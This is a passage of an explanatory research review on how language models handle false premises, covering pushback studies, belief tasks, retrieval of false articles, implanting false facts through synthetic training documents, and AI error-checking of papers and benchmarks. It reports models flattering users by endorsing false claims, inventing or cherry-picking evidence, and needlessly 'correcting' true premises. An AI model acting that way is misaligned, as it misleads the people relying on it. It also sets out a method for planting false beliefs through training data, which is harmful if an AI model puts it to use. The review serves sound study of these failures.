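A judge model then classified each reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or neutral. Its F1 score was 0.93 on nearly 400 replies that people had also labelled. The table shows the share of false claims that each model failed to dispute, averaged over the five strengths and counting neutral replies as failures.

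| Model | Reasoning off or minimal | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 54.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 45.3% | 32.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 40.3% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.7% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 26.3% |

With reasoning on, the models still left 26% to 42% of the false claims unchallenged, and 37% to 70% at the greatest strength. Some of the improvement came from the models disagreeing more in general. Reasoning raised Qwen 3 8B's accuracy on false claims by 12.5 points but lowered its accuracy on true claims by 7 points.

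The researchers ran these tests in December 2025, and all the commercial models now have newer versions. A model may also go along with the strongest requests even when it notices the false claim, because a request for a report proving a claim is a request for one-sided writing, which the model could supply as a speechwriter would. But someone reading the finished report couldn't tell whether the model had noticed.

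Sathyanathan and her colleagues read 240 cases in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim, to find out how the reasoning went wrong. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty while reasoning but not in its answer. In 82% of those uncertain cases, it made small errors while gathering evidence, and the later steps built on them. For example, a model that wrongly puts the Volga's length at 2,500 km can compare that figure correctly with the Danube's length and conclude that the Danube is longer.

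In 43% of the 240 cases, the model chose evidence that supported the claim, left out evidence against it or misrepresented facts. About 12% contained invented evidence, nearly always in reply to the two kinds of writing request. All 240 cases were failures, so these percentages don't measure how often the models fail. Selective use of evidence also seems different from ignorance, because a model must have some contrary information to leave it out.

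### Whether the reader notices

*Pushback in a Haystack* also tested what people take from such replies. The participants were 300 crowd workers, 100 each who spoke English, German or Chinese as a first language. Each participant rated the accuracy of a false statement on a five-point scale, read a model's reply to a student who had asked about it, copied out the three best search terms, and rated the statement again. The search-term task hid the purpose of the study and led participants to read about as attentively as a busy student would.

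Everyone did this for five statements. The replies came from earlier in the study. Depending on the group, they contained explicit refutation, only indirect pushback, agreement followed by indirect pushback, or only agreement.

Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered accuracy ratings of the statements, and even that often failed. English speakers rated the statement somewhat or very inaccurate 46.7% of the time after an explicit refutation and 28.7% of the time after indirect pushback. For German speakers, the figures were 43.8% and 28.6%.

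Among Chinese speakers, only replies that agreed first and then pushed back indirectly shifted ratings significantly. Readers who are used to indirect criticism may recognise it more easily, but then indirect pushback alone should have worked too. The three language groups also saw different statements, and the Chinese speakers had more education on average. Only about 25 readers per language saw each kind of reply, and with twelve such groups, one surprising result could be chance.

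The study made pushback easier to find than it normally is. All the replies were of moderate length, and the relevant phrases had to appear in the first fifth. A typical reply to a student or professor ran to 47 lines, two or three of which contained pushback. But the researchers picked difficult statements, each of which at least one model had failed to reject even when asked directly. People would presumably need less persuading to reject an easier one, such as the claim that sunspots peak once a century.

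### Correcting a user who only asked about a belief

Models can also object when they shouldn't. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues reported this failure in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, after testing 24 models on 13,000 questions. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, Zou gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT he believes people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT explains that the 10% figure is a myth and doesn't acknowledge that the user believes it.

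Press accounts disagree about what the models failed to do. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* reports that they failed to correct false beliefs, which is nearly the reverse of Zou's example. The publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), reports that they failed to acknowledge false beliefs. That version matches the task, which *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) describes and repeats on ten newer or smaller open models.

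In this task, the user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", and the right answer is always yes. Nguyen and Salim used 500 true claims and 500 false ones. On average, the models' accuracy was 28 points lower when the claim was false. With "I vaguely remember" in place of "I believe", the gap was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher on false claims. One would expect this pattern if the models were answering whether the user's attitude is justified, since doubting a false claim is reasonable.

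The models' reasoning supports this explanation. In 42.9% of a sample of their chains of thought, the models mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, those chains led to the right answer only 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the other chains. Instructions also affected accuracy. On false claims introduced by "believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain", it averaged 48.3% without special instructions, 37.2% when the instructions required fact-checking and 80.7% when they forbade it.

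Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models are capable of the task but confuse it with another one. Their instruction test leaves room for doubt, because a model that simply said yes more often would also have scored higher. A further experiment addressed that doubt for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, by reducing the weight it gave to the words of the claim while it wrote its answer. Its accuracy in confirming false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy in rejecting the same kind of claim when asked if it was true fell only from 83% to 80%. In the other nine models, the change had little or mixed effect.

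The same false claim can therefore get too little scrutiny in a request for search terms and too much in a question about the user's own beliefs. "Do I believe that X?" looks more like "Is it true that X?" than a request for search terms about X does.

### Accommodation or a habit of agreeing

Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026), in *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that models fail to challenge harmful beliefs because they accommodate them, as people do in conversation, without enough of the vigilance that normally limits accommodation. If so, a model should leave a false claim unchallenged more often when the claim is in the background of a request, is worded as settled, or seems to come from a reliable source.

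The results from the exam statements fit these predictions. The models objected most when the statement was the question itself, and less when it came from a textbook. As predicted, they objected less as the presupposition grew stronger across the five levels, although those requests become more demanding as they become more certain. The effect of the source also has a simpler explanation. Textbooks are right more often than friends, so a model that is unsure of a statement has reason to treat a textbook as better evidence.

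The rival explanation is that training rewards agreement. Developers commonly have people compare pairs of replies, then train the model to write the kind people prefer. If people prefer replies that agree with them, the model learns to agree, which researchers call sycophancy. Sathyanathan and her colleagues lean towards this explanation. They suggest that a presupposition reveals what the user believes and that models treat agreement with it as the desired outcome. They also think that training models to reach a single confident answer makes this tendency worse.

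Training can change how much a model agrees. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, cite work in which training on specially written examples reduced agreement with false beliefs, and other work in which training a model to be warmer increased it. But this doesn't show where the tendency came from, because training can change a tendency it didn't create.

The two explanations make different predictions when a researcher varies separately whether a claim is in the background and whether the user would like it to be true. For example, someone who wrongly thinks that people with diabetes can't eat fruit would be glad to learn that they can.

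| What the user writes | If models accommodate | If models seek agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Since my diabetes means I can never eat fruit again, what can I have for dessert? | The claim passes, because it is in the background | The model corrects it, because the user will be pleased |
| I've bet my brother that the Danube is the longest river in Europe. I'm right, aren't I? | The model corrects it, because it is the question | The claim passes, because the user wants to hear yes |

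The belief study counts against the simplest form of the agreement explanation, because models often answered no when "Yes, you believe that" would have been both true and agreeable. Accommodation explains the result somewhat better, since repeating the claim in a question may bring it out of the background. But nobody seems to have predicted the result from that idea.

Kumar and Chopra give more direct evidence that agreeing with users doesn't fully explain why models accept false statements. They asked eight models trivia questions and added a note endorsing a wrong answer, either from a "verified source" or from the user, who claimed to be an expert and fairly sure. The verified source made seven of the models abandon between 45% and 88% of their correct answers, while the eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, resisted both notes. In most models, the verified source had more effect than the user.

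They then looked for the two effects inside the open models. They averaged a model's activations on prompts with the source's wrong answer, subtracted the average on prompts without it, and scaled the difference to length 1. This gives a direction $\hat{v}$ for deference to the source, and the same procedure gives another for deference to the user. Removing a direction from an internal state $h$ means subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along it:

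$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}.$$

In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source direction reduced agreement with wrong sources by 69.6 points and with wrong users by 16.8. Removing the user direction reduced agreement with users by 41.6 points and with sources by 10.8. Two other models showed the same pattern, but in a fourth the researchers couldn't separate the source's effect from a general change in the model's persona.

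A single habit of agreeing with whatever is in the prompt would not produce this pattern. But training could have produced two habits, since developers also train models to rely on search results. The notes also differed in confidence as well as origin, because a verified source sounds more certain than a user who is only fairly sure. Finally, the notes stated the wrong answer openly, so the experiment tested deference to assertions, and its results may not apply to presuppositions.

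Comparing a model before and after training on people's preferences would help to settle the question. If the earlier version lets through just as many false assumptions, preference training can't have caused the habit, and the model would have learned it from ordinary text, in which people often accommodate one another. If the rate rises during this stage, the reward for agreement is at least partly to blame. Both could be true, since a model could learn the habit from text and then do it more because raters like it.

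### "Wait a minute" and the cost of objecting

As a simple remedy, Cheng and colleagues proposed making the model's reply begin with the words "Wait a minute". The model then has to continue from an interruption, and an objection is a likely continuation. *Pushback in a Haystack* tests this on 500 requests for each model and language, in English and in translation. The phrase increased pushback against false statements. For some models in English, pushback became as frequent as when the user asked directly whether the statement was true. Praise and confirmation became less common but didn't always disappear.

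Some of the models also began to push back more against true statements. This is predictable, because the phrase starts the reply with an interruption before the model has found a reason to interrupt. For the same reason, the phrase's success doesn't favour either explanation. It might prompt the model to check the claim, or simply make disagreement the natural way to continue.

The Qwen 3.5 models, which pushed back most reliably without help, wrote "wait" in more than 95% of their chains of thought, compared with 2.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The word may mark where a model goes back to check the user's statement, but the models differ in many other ways that could explain why Qwen pushed back more reliably.

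More elaborate remedies have the same drawback. In the usual one, a model lists the presuppositions of a question, checks each as a separate claim and then writes the answer. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, compared several such methods on four sets of questions, including one about cancer. In nearly every case, the methods that caught more false presuppositions also "corrected" more true ones.

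The weak point was fact-checking. Wang and colleagues gave the models presuppositions that people had already picked out, so the models only had to judge whether they were true. On the cancer questions, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 96% of the false presuppositions but accepted only 31% of the true ones. On questions that a program had built from a database of general facts, it rejected 93.7% of the false ones and accepted 76.3% of the true ones. The smaller models mostly accepted fewer than half of the true ones in either set of questions.

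Wang and colleagues read 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and found a false assumption in about 13%. If 13% of assumptions were false, only about 17% of Gemini's objections on the cancer questions would be justified, and about 37% on the general ones. Simply answering the question did best on the researchers' overall score, which gives a weight of 13% to questions with false assumptions and 87% to those with true ones. But when an assumption is true, that score gives full marks to any reply that doesn't challenge it, however good or bad the rest of the answer is. It also counts missed errors and needless corrections as equally bad.

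Missing a false assumption and wrongly correcting a true one often aren't equally harmful. Suppose a method gains as many points on questions with false assumptions as it loses on questions with true ones. If 13% of questions contain a false assumption, the method is worth using when missing one does more than about 6.7 times as much harm as wrongly correcting a true one (0.87 divided by 0.13). The ratio of harms may be lower than that for a student looking for search terms, but it is probably much higher for a patient who wrongly assumes that her cancer is untreatable. Wang and colleagues point out that false assumptions may be more common in questions about medicine and law, where most people who ask know little. If 30% of such questions contained one, the required ratio would fall to about 2.3.

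## Experiments with false documents and false training text

Language models also take premises from text that the user didn't write. A retrieval system searches for documents relevant to a question and passes them to a language model, which uses them to answer. AI research assistants repeat this many times and choose what to search for. Models also learn from training text, some of which is false.

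### One false article in the search results

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) measured how much harm a single false article does. They had GPT-5 write four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and removed any question GPT-5 could often answer without searching. Six OpenAI models then answered 587 questions using a search tool. In half the runs, the top result of the first search was a false article about the question's topic, with invented figures, studies or quotations. The models could search again and read as many true articles as they needed.

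| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The other two models got nearly everything wrong in both conditions. GPT-5 used its tools only slightly more when the false article was present, 6.61 times per question instead of 6.45. The models stayed confident in their wrong answers. People who used the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, though this was a small sample from one world.

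The drop in accuracy doesn't show exactly how often the models repeated the false claim, since some of the extra wrong answers may have had other causes. The false article also had unusual advantages. It always came first and addressed the question's topic directly, while no single true article contained the whole answer. Shah and Ozgur suspect position matters most, but they didn't test any other position. All six models are now more than a year old.

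Because the worlds were fictional, the models had no prior knowledge to check the article against. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) tests models that have such knowledge, and reports how often GPT-5 recognised false claims before and after it read fabricated evidence for them.

| Difficulty of the claims | Before | After one round of evidence | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.6% | 76.6% | 62.6% |
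| Medium | 97.5% | 50.9% | 34.0% |
| Hard | 95.3% | 38.8% | 24.6% |

GPT-5 could reject nearly all of these claims, but it accepted many of them after one round of evidence. The three levels began within about 4 points of one another and ended 38 points apart. Firmer prior knowledge therefore seems to give some protection, although accuracy is only a rough measure of confidence. The result fits Kumar and Chopra's finding that a note from a "verified source" made most models abandon many of their correct answers.

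### Who made the claim, and how often it appears

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied the effect of the source by giving 13 open models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event. For example, the tables might give different nationalities for the same woman. If $A$ is the answer in one table, the preference for that table's source is

$$P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named}).$$

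Most of the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users, but this order was easy to reverse. The researchers set a government agency against social media users in three ways and measured how much the preference changed.

| Support for the social media answer | Average shift | Answer the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points | Social media |
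| The same two users, named above a single copy | 6.2 points | Government |
| One user, with the table shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |

Two users persuaded the models only when the text appeared twice, and one user could also persuade them by repeating it. So the models responded mainly to repetition rather than to the number of people who agreed. People have a similar weakness and rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before.

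Models can also identify the better source and then ignore it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, along with each source's record. One source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. There were only two possible answers, so the second source had done no better than chance, and a reader with no other evidence should follow the first. If the researchers swap the records, the reader should switch too.

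| Model | Identified the better source | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |

GPT-5.4 could identify the more reliable source every time, but its choices hardly depended on which source was more reliable. GPT-6 Sol always followed the source with the better record, so not all current models have this weakness, at least when the prompt states the records outright.

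Telling models to be critical helps much more in some experiments than in others. When Schuster and colleagues told their models to assess each source's credibility and disregard repetition, the models' preferences moved in the right direction, but usually not far enough to restore the original order. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model first judged how trustworthy its documents were, and its score on questions that invite common misconceptions rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

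Zhang and colleagues got larger gains with more specific help. Restating the relevant facts about the sources at the end of the prompt raised the effect of swapping the records from 1.0 to 25.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B. Arranging those facts by source added nothing, but a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64.4 points, so the model evidently needed to be told how to use the facts as well as what they were. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect never rose above 0.6 points.

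### Allowing for a speaker's motives

A well-informed source may still have a reason to mislead, such as a sales commission. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments that tested "motivational vigilance", which means taking such reasons into account.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated how many more blue dots than yellow ones a blurred picture contained. They then saw a number from another player and could revise their estimates. Both models moved less towards the number when it was deliberate advice than when it was the other player's own answer, seen secretly. People do the same, which makes sense because advice can be self-serving.

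The second experiment used recommendations about money, property and medicine. The speaker was a stranger, a neighbour, a friend or a lover, who stood to gain anything from nothing to $1,000. Wu and colleagues compared the models with a mathematical account of a rational listener, who assumes that a speaker cares about

$$\lambda R_L + (1-\lambda) R_S,$$

where $R_L$ is the listener's benefit, $R_S$ is the speaker's own, and $\lambda$ runs from 0 for a selfish speaker to 1 for an altruistic one. The listener then works backwards from the recommendation. A selfish speaker with a large commission would recommend even a bad product, so the recommendation is weak evidence that the product is good.

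Each model rated the speakers' trustworthiness, the incentives and the products separately. The researchers put the first two ratings into the formula and correlated its predictions with the product ratings. The correlations were 0.79 to 0.91 for four large models that don't reason before answering, about 0.7 for the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.29 to 0.61 for three small models.

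The third experiment replaced the invented speakers with 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The correlations for three of the large models fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding an instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised them to between 0.03 and 0.31. The fit was worse for long transcripts than short ones, which suggests that other details distract the models from the speaker's motives.

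Differences in method may explain some of the fall. In the second experiment, the models rated all 16 combinations of speaker and payment in one conversation, which makes the differences easy to notice. In the third, they rated each advert in a separate conversation. All the channels were also being paid, so incentives may have varied less, which alone can lower a correlation. The figures also measure whether a model's ratings were consistent with each other, not whether it was right about the products.

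### False facts in training text

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on text that consistently asserted a false fact:

1. They described a world in which the fact is true, including background and consequences.
2. A language model wrote 40,000 documents from that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
3. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained an existing model on the mixture.

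The experiments covered 24 false facts, usually one at a time, with the model Llama 3.3 70B. To measure belief, the researchers tested whether the model used the fact in tasks that didn't mention it, whether it defended the fact when challenged, and whether activation classifiers labeled the fact as true. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), the tasks included writing software for an oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The challenges included warning the model that it had just learned something false and having it debate another model for four turns.

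The facts ranged from plausible to absurd:

| Kind of fact | Example | How well it took hold |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Classifiers could not distinguish any of these from true facts |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly survived challenges; classifiers missed three of five |
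| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly survived challenges, but classifiers could detect it |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under challenge, and classifiers could detect it |

The classifier results come from a stricter test on a smaller model, in which researchers trained the classifiers specifically to find implanted falsehoods. Even when a classifier succeeds, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves the falsehoods, because the classifier may be detecting some other oddity in the synthetic text.

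Stating the false fact in the prompt also made the model use it, but the model often stopped using it when challenged. Longer reasoning didn't reliably weaken the model's belief in false facts it had learned in training. Belief can depend on the task. In the gravity example, the model used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

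Models probably accept plausible false claims more easily because those claims need less evidence. On most measures, the probability the model assigned to the false answer before training accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well it accepted the claim afterwards. In Bayesian terms, a claim with odds of 1 to 4 needs evidence that favours it by a factor of four to reach even odds, while a claim with odds of 1 to a million needs a factor of a million.

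An absurd claim also conflicts with more of what the model has learned elsewhere. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, planets could not keep stable orbits, but very little depends on whether a golfer turned down an offer. A challenger can therefore raise many more objections to the false law of gravity. Slocum and colleagues' results don't separate this explanation from the one based on odds, since absurd claims tend to have low odds and also conflict with more of what the model has learned.

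The documents' apparent credibility made almost no difference. Models learned the facts about equally well whether the documents cited famous experts, fictional ones or nobody. It mattered more that the documents agreed with one another and stated the fact directly.

Ordinary training text seldom repeats a falsehood so consistently. The effect usually appeared with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and the absurd facts needed more. It is also unclear what the tests measure. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a trained model may only be playing a role. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that models sometimes recalled an implanted fact accurately when asked but didn't apply it in a more complex task.

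In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt before each document. They then put new false facts in the same place. On simple questions, the share of replies that acted on the new fact without mentioning where it came from rose from 9% before training to 65% with 100 training facts and 86% with 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made the task easier. When challenged, the model gave up the new facts more readily than models trained on one fact at a time.

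### A false premise in a valid argument

Suppose a model that has learned the false baking temperature plans a baker's morning:

1. Cakes bake at 450°F.
2. The oven is at 70°F and warms by 20°F a minute.
3. It must warm by 380°F, which takes 19 minutes.
4. The cakes go in at 8:00, so the baker must switch the oven on by 7:41.

Lines 3 and 4 follow from the premises, but the conclusion is false. The right temperature is 350°F, so the oven has to warm by only 280°F. This takes 14 minutes, so the baker can wait until 7:46.

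Someone who checks only the reasoning can't find the mistake. If $T$ is the baking temperature, the warming time in minutes is

$$\frac{T - 70}{20},$$

and this is correct for both 450 and 350. The steps establish only that *if* cakes bake at 450°F, the baker must switch the oven on by 7:41, which is true. The argument with 350°F is equally valid and leads to 7:46. A checker of steps must approve both arguments, although their conclusions conflict, so its approval can't show which temperature is right.

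The conclusion also looks plausible, since 19 minutes is an ordinary time to preheat an oven. To find the error, a checker has to compare line 1 with something outside the argument, such as a cookbook or a burnt cake. More thought may not be enough. In one example from Slocum and colleagues, a model trained on this false fact noted in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F. A model's own early reasoning errors can pass through later steps in the same way.

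### Tracking sources and checking premises

A system can record where each claim came from, so that a reader who doubts a claim can trace it to a particular page. The experiments on source records suggest that the model also needs this information when it decides which claims to accept, preferably with a rule for using it. *ReliableRAG* (2026) builds this into retrieval by attaching a credibility score to each document. One of its tests gives every true document a score of 10 and every false one a score of 1, which shows the best such a system could do. In practice, a program has to assign the scores, and it can misjudge the same documents as the model.

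A citation in the finished answer is weaker protection. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) notes that a model may answer from memory and then add a plausible citation that had no influence on the answer. Training can also remove useful attributions. Before Sutradhar and Roger trained their model, it nearly always named the prompt as its source when it went along with a false fact. Naming the source was a failure for their purpose, but it would help a reader find the premise to check.

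Comparing several sources helps only if they are independent. Suppose two sources give one answer and a third gives another, and each is right 80% of the time on a question with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} = 80\%.$$

If the second source merely copied the first, there are really only two sources, and the probability is 50%.

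Some models can distinguish repeated evidence from separate evidence when the prompt explains where the reports came from. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2.0 points, having a second person pass on the same evidence changed them by 5.7, and having that person provide separate evidence changed them by 58.7. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested were far more sensitive to repetition, perhaps because they were older or because the prompts didn't trace each table to its origin. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% in a small model by training it to give the same answer with and without a repeated table and telling it to consider credibility.

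A system can also check a premise before it reasons or writes. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a program searched for documents about the claim in a user's request and blocked the request from reaching the model if the documents contradicted the claim. This sharply reduced how much misinformation Llama 3.3 70B wrote. The check would probably have caught the cake temperature, but one false article at the top of the search results might defeat it.

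In *The Facade of Truth*, GPT-5 rejected nearly all of the false claims before it read any documents, which suggests asking the model about a premise first. If its answer conflicts with the documents, that would be a reason to look further, but it would not show which was wrong, since the documents may report something that happened after the model's training.

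## Errors found in published work and in deployed checking

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers planted the errors and so knew how many there were. Published work contains errors that its writers and expert reviewers missed. These are more direct evidence that inconspicuous errors survive careful reading, but they are harder to count.

### Faulty questions in AI benchmarks

Developers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with official answers. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Fourteen experts reviewed 100 random questions from each subject. They checked whether each question was clear, had exactly one right option, and had that option as its official answer, consulting the question's original source where they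 could find it. Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology sample and estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error.

Some of these faults are conspicuous. One logic question treats $(F \wedge L) \wedge \neg C$ as correct and $F \wedge L \wedge \neg C$ as incorrect, although both mean "F and L, and not C". But nearly all the questions on global facts required the experts to look something up, and the sources sometimes disagreed, for instance about perceived corruption in Ethiopian political parties. (The paper has a small fault of its own. It puts the share of virology questions with a wrong official answer at 30% in one passage and 33% in another.)

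The errors affected comparisons between models. Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on all the virology questions but tied for first on those without errors. Only 43 questions in the sample had no errors, though, so each answer was worth more than two percentage points.

FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a much harder benchmark that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. At its release, Epoch estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty (*Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*). In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a full human review would follow. The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), it fixes 135 problems and drops 12, together 42% of the original 350.

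Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". Every model's score rose after the correction, but the rankings stayed similar. The 7% and the 42% may not cover exactly the same kinds of error, though even the one-third with apparently fatal errors is almost five times the original estimate.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software. A program runs tests on the model's solution, which must pass all of them. OpenAI created this version in 2024 because the original SWE-bench contained unfair problems. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

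Many unfair problems still got through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49, the tests rejected correct solutions for not following details that the task never mentioned. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description didn't include that name.

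A reviewer could read that description and those tests separately and find nothing wrong with either. The fault appears only when someone asks whether a competent programmer could pass the tests from the description alone.

The 59.4% does not apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI chose the 138 for being hard to solve, and unfair tests can make a problem hard to solve. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the overall share would be 16.4%, but some of them may be flawed too. An audit of problems that models fail is also poorly suited to finding tests that are too lenient and accept wrong solutions.

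Suspicious successes can also expose flaws. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one, its reasoning referred to the software's release notes, which helped it guess an unstated requirement. OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but later found serious flaws in about 30% of its 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

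### Language models as readers of scientific papers

*Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early test in which Liu and Shah planted one error in each of 13 computer science papers, and language models found 7. GPT-4 did badly when asked for a general review of a paper, but better when asked to look for errors. Similarly, a model found more omissions in moral reasoning when its instructions named them.

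In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 83 recent papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged, either by withdrawing the paper or by replying to a critic on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published research. OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1% of the errors with a precision of 6.1%, so only about one flag in 16 matched an acknowledged error. Over eight runs, the models rarely found the same errors again.

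That precision may be an underestimate, because Son and colleagues counted every flag that didn't match an acknowledged error as a false alarm. They considered it highly unlikely that many of these flags pointed to genuine errors, and experts who examined some of the output found that it contained misunderstandings typical of students. But other evidence suggests that papers contain many unacknowledged errors.

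In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. They used one model call to list possible mistakes and another to try to remove the false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers.

The researchers then examined all 316 flags in a sample of 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They judged the flags without consulting the papers' authors. To measure the hit rate, they planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that team members had helped write, and the checker found 60% of the errors.

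One confirmed mistake was in a paper that gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs and reported training on the first 15 million. The dataset has about 0.3 million pairs. The paper's two figures are consistent with each other, so the text gives no sign of the error. The checker had no search tool, so it must have learned the right figure in its own training.

The 83.2% includes many trivial mistakes, such as wrong cross-references. The researchers judged that 86 of the 316 flags were mistakes that could affect a paper's results or mislead a typical reader, so precision is 27% if only those count. It would probably be lower on a random sample of papers, because the researchers chose 60 that each had at least one flag marked as potentially serious.

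*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested only errors serious enough to invalidate a key claim. Language models planted 713 such errors, one per test case, in papers from a 2025 machine learning conference. The best checker, GPT-5, included the altered passage among its top three suspected passages in 19.2% of cases and among its top ten in 39.1%. A person who checked every suspected passage would therefore read about 16 passages per planted error found using the top-three lists, and about 26 using the top-ten lists. Some of the other suspected passages may have contained real mistakes from the original papers, in which case the person would find more errors than these figures count.

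Google's Paper Assistant Tool gets a higher hit rate by dividing the work. It splits a paper by theme and gives the harder parts more computing time. Separate model calls examine each part with access to the whole paper, and a final call combines their reports and uses web search to catch invented references.

In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested the tool on 29 errors in equations and proofs from Son and colleagues' collection. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16, and the full tool found 26. In a paper on Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false claim that the tool refuted with a counterexample.

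Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with o3's 21.1%, but that figure covers errors of every kind, including duplicated images. o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs when it had four attempts. The new test also gave credit for any logically equivalent description of an error, and it measured only the share of errors found.

| Checker | Errors tested | Who confirmed them | Hit rate | Precision |
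|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (Son and colleagues) | 91 real errors of all kinds | The papers' authors | 21.1% | 6.1% |
| Google's tool (Jayaram and colleagues) | 29 of the same errors, in equations and proofs | The papers' authors | 89.7% | Not measured |
| GPT-5 (Xi and colleagues) | 713 planted errors | Not needed, since they were planted | 39.1% in ten guesses | Not measured |
| GPT-5 with a second check (Bianchi and colleagues) | 90 planted errors for the hit rate, 316 flags for precision | The researchers | 60.0% | 83.2% |

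Google also offered its tool to authors before the submission deadlines of two computer science conferences, and the tool reviewed more than 4,700 papers. At ICML, a machine learning conference, 35.4% of the 733 authors who answered a survey said it had found significant theoretical errors that took more than an hour to fix. At STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, 11.6% of 124 respondents said the same. One author described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months".

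Only 64.8% of the ICML respondents and 55.8% of the STOC respondents called the feedback mostly or entirely factual. Authors who found the tool useful may also have been more likely to answer. But authors know their own papers, so they can often dismiss a false alarm quickly.

### When one statement in a hundred is wrong

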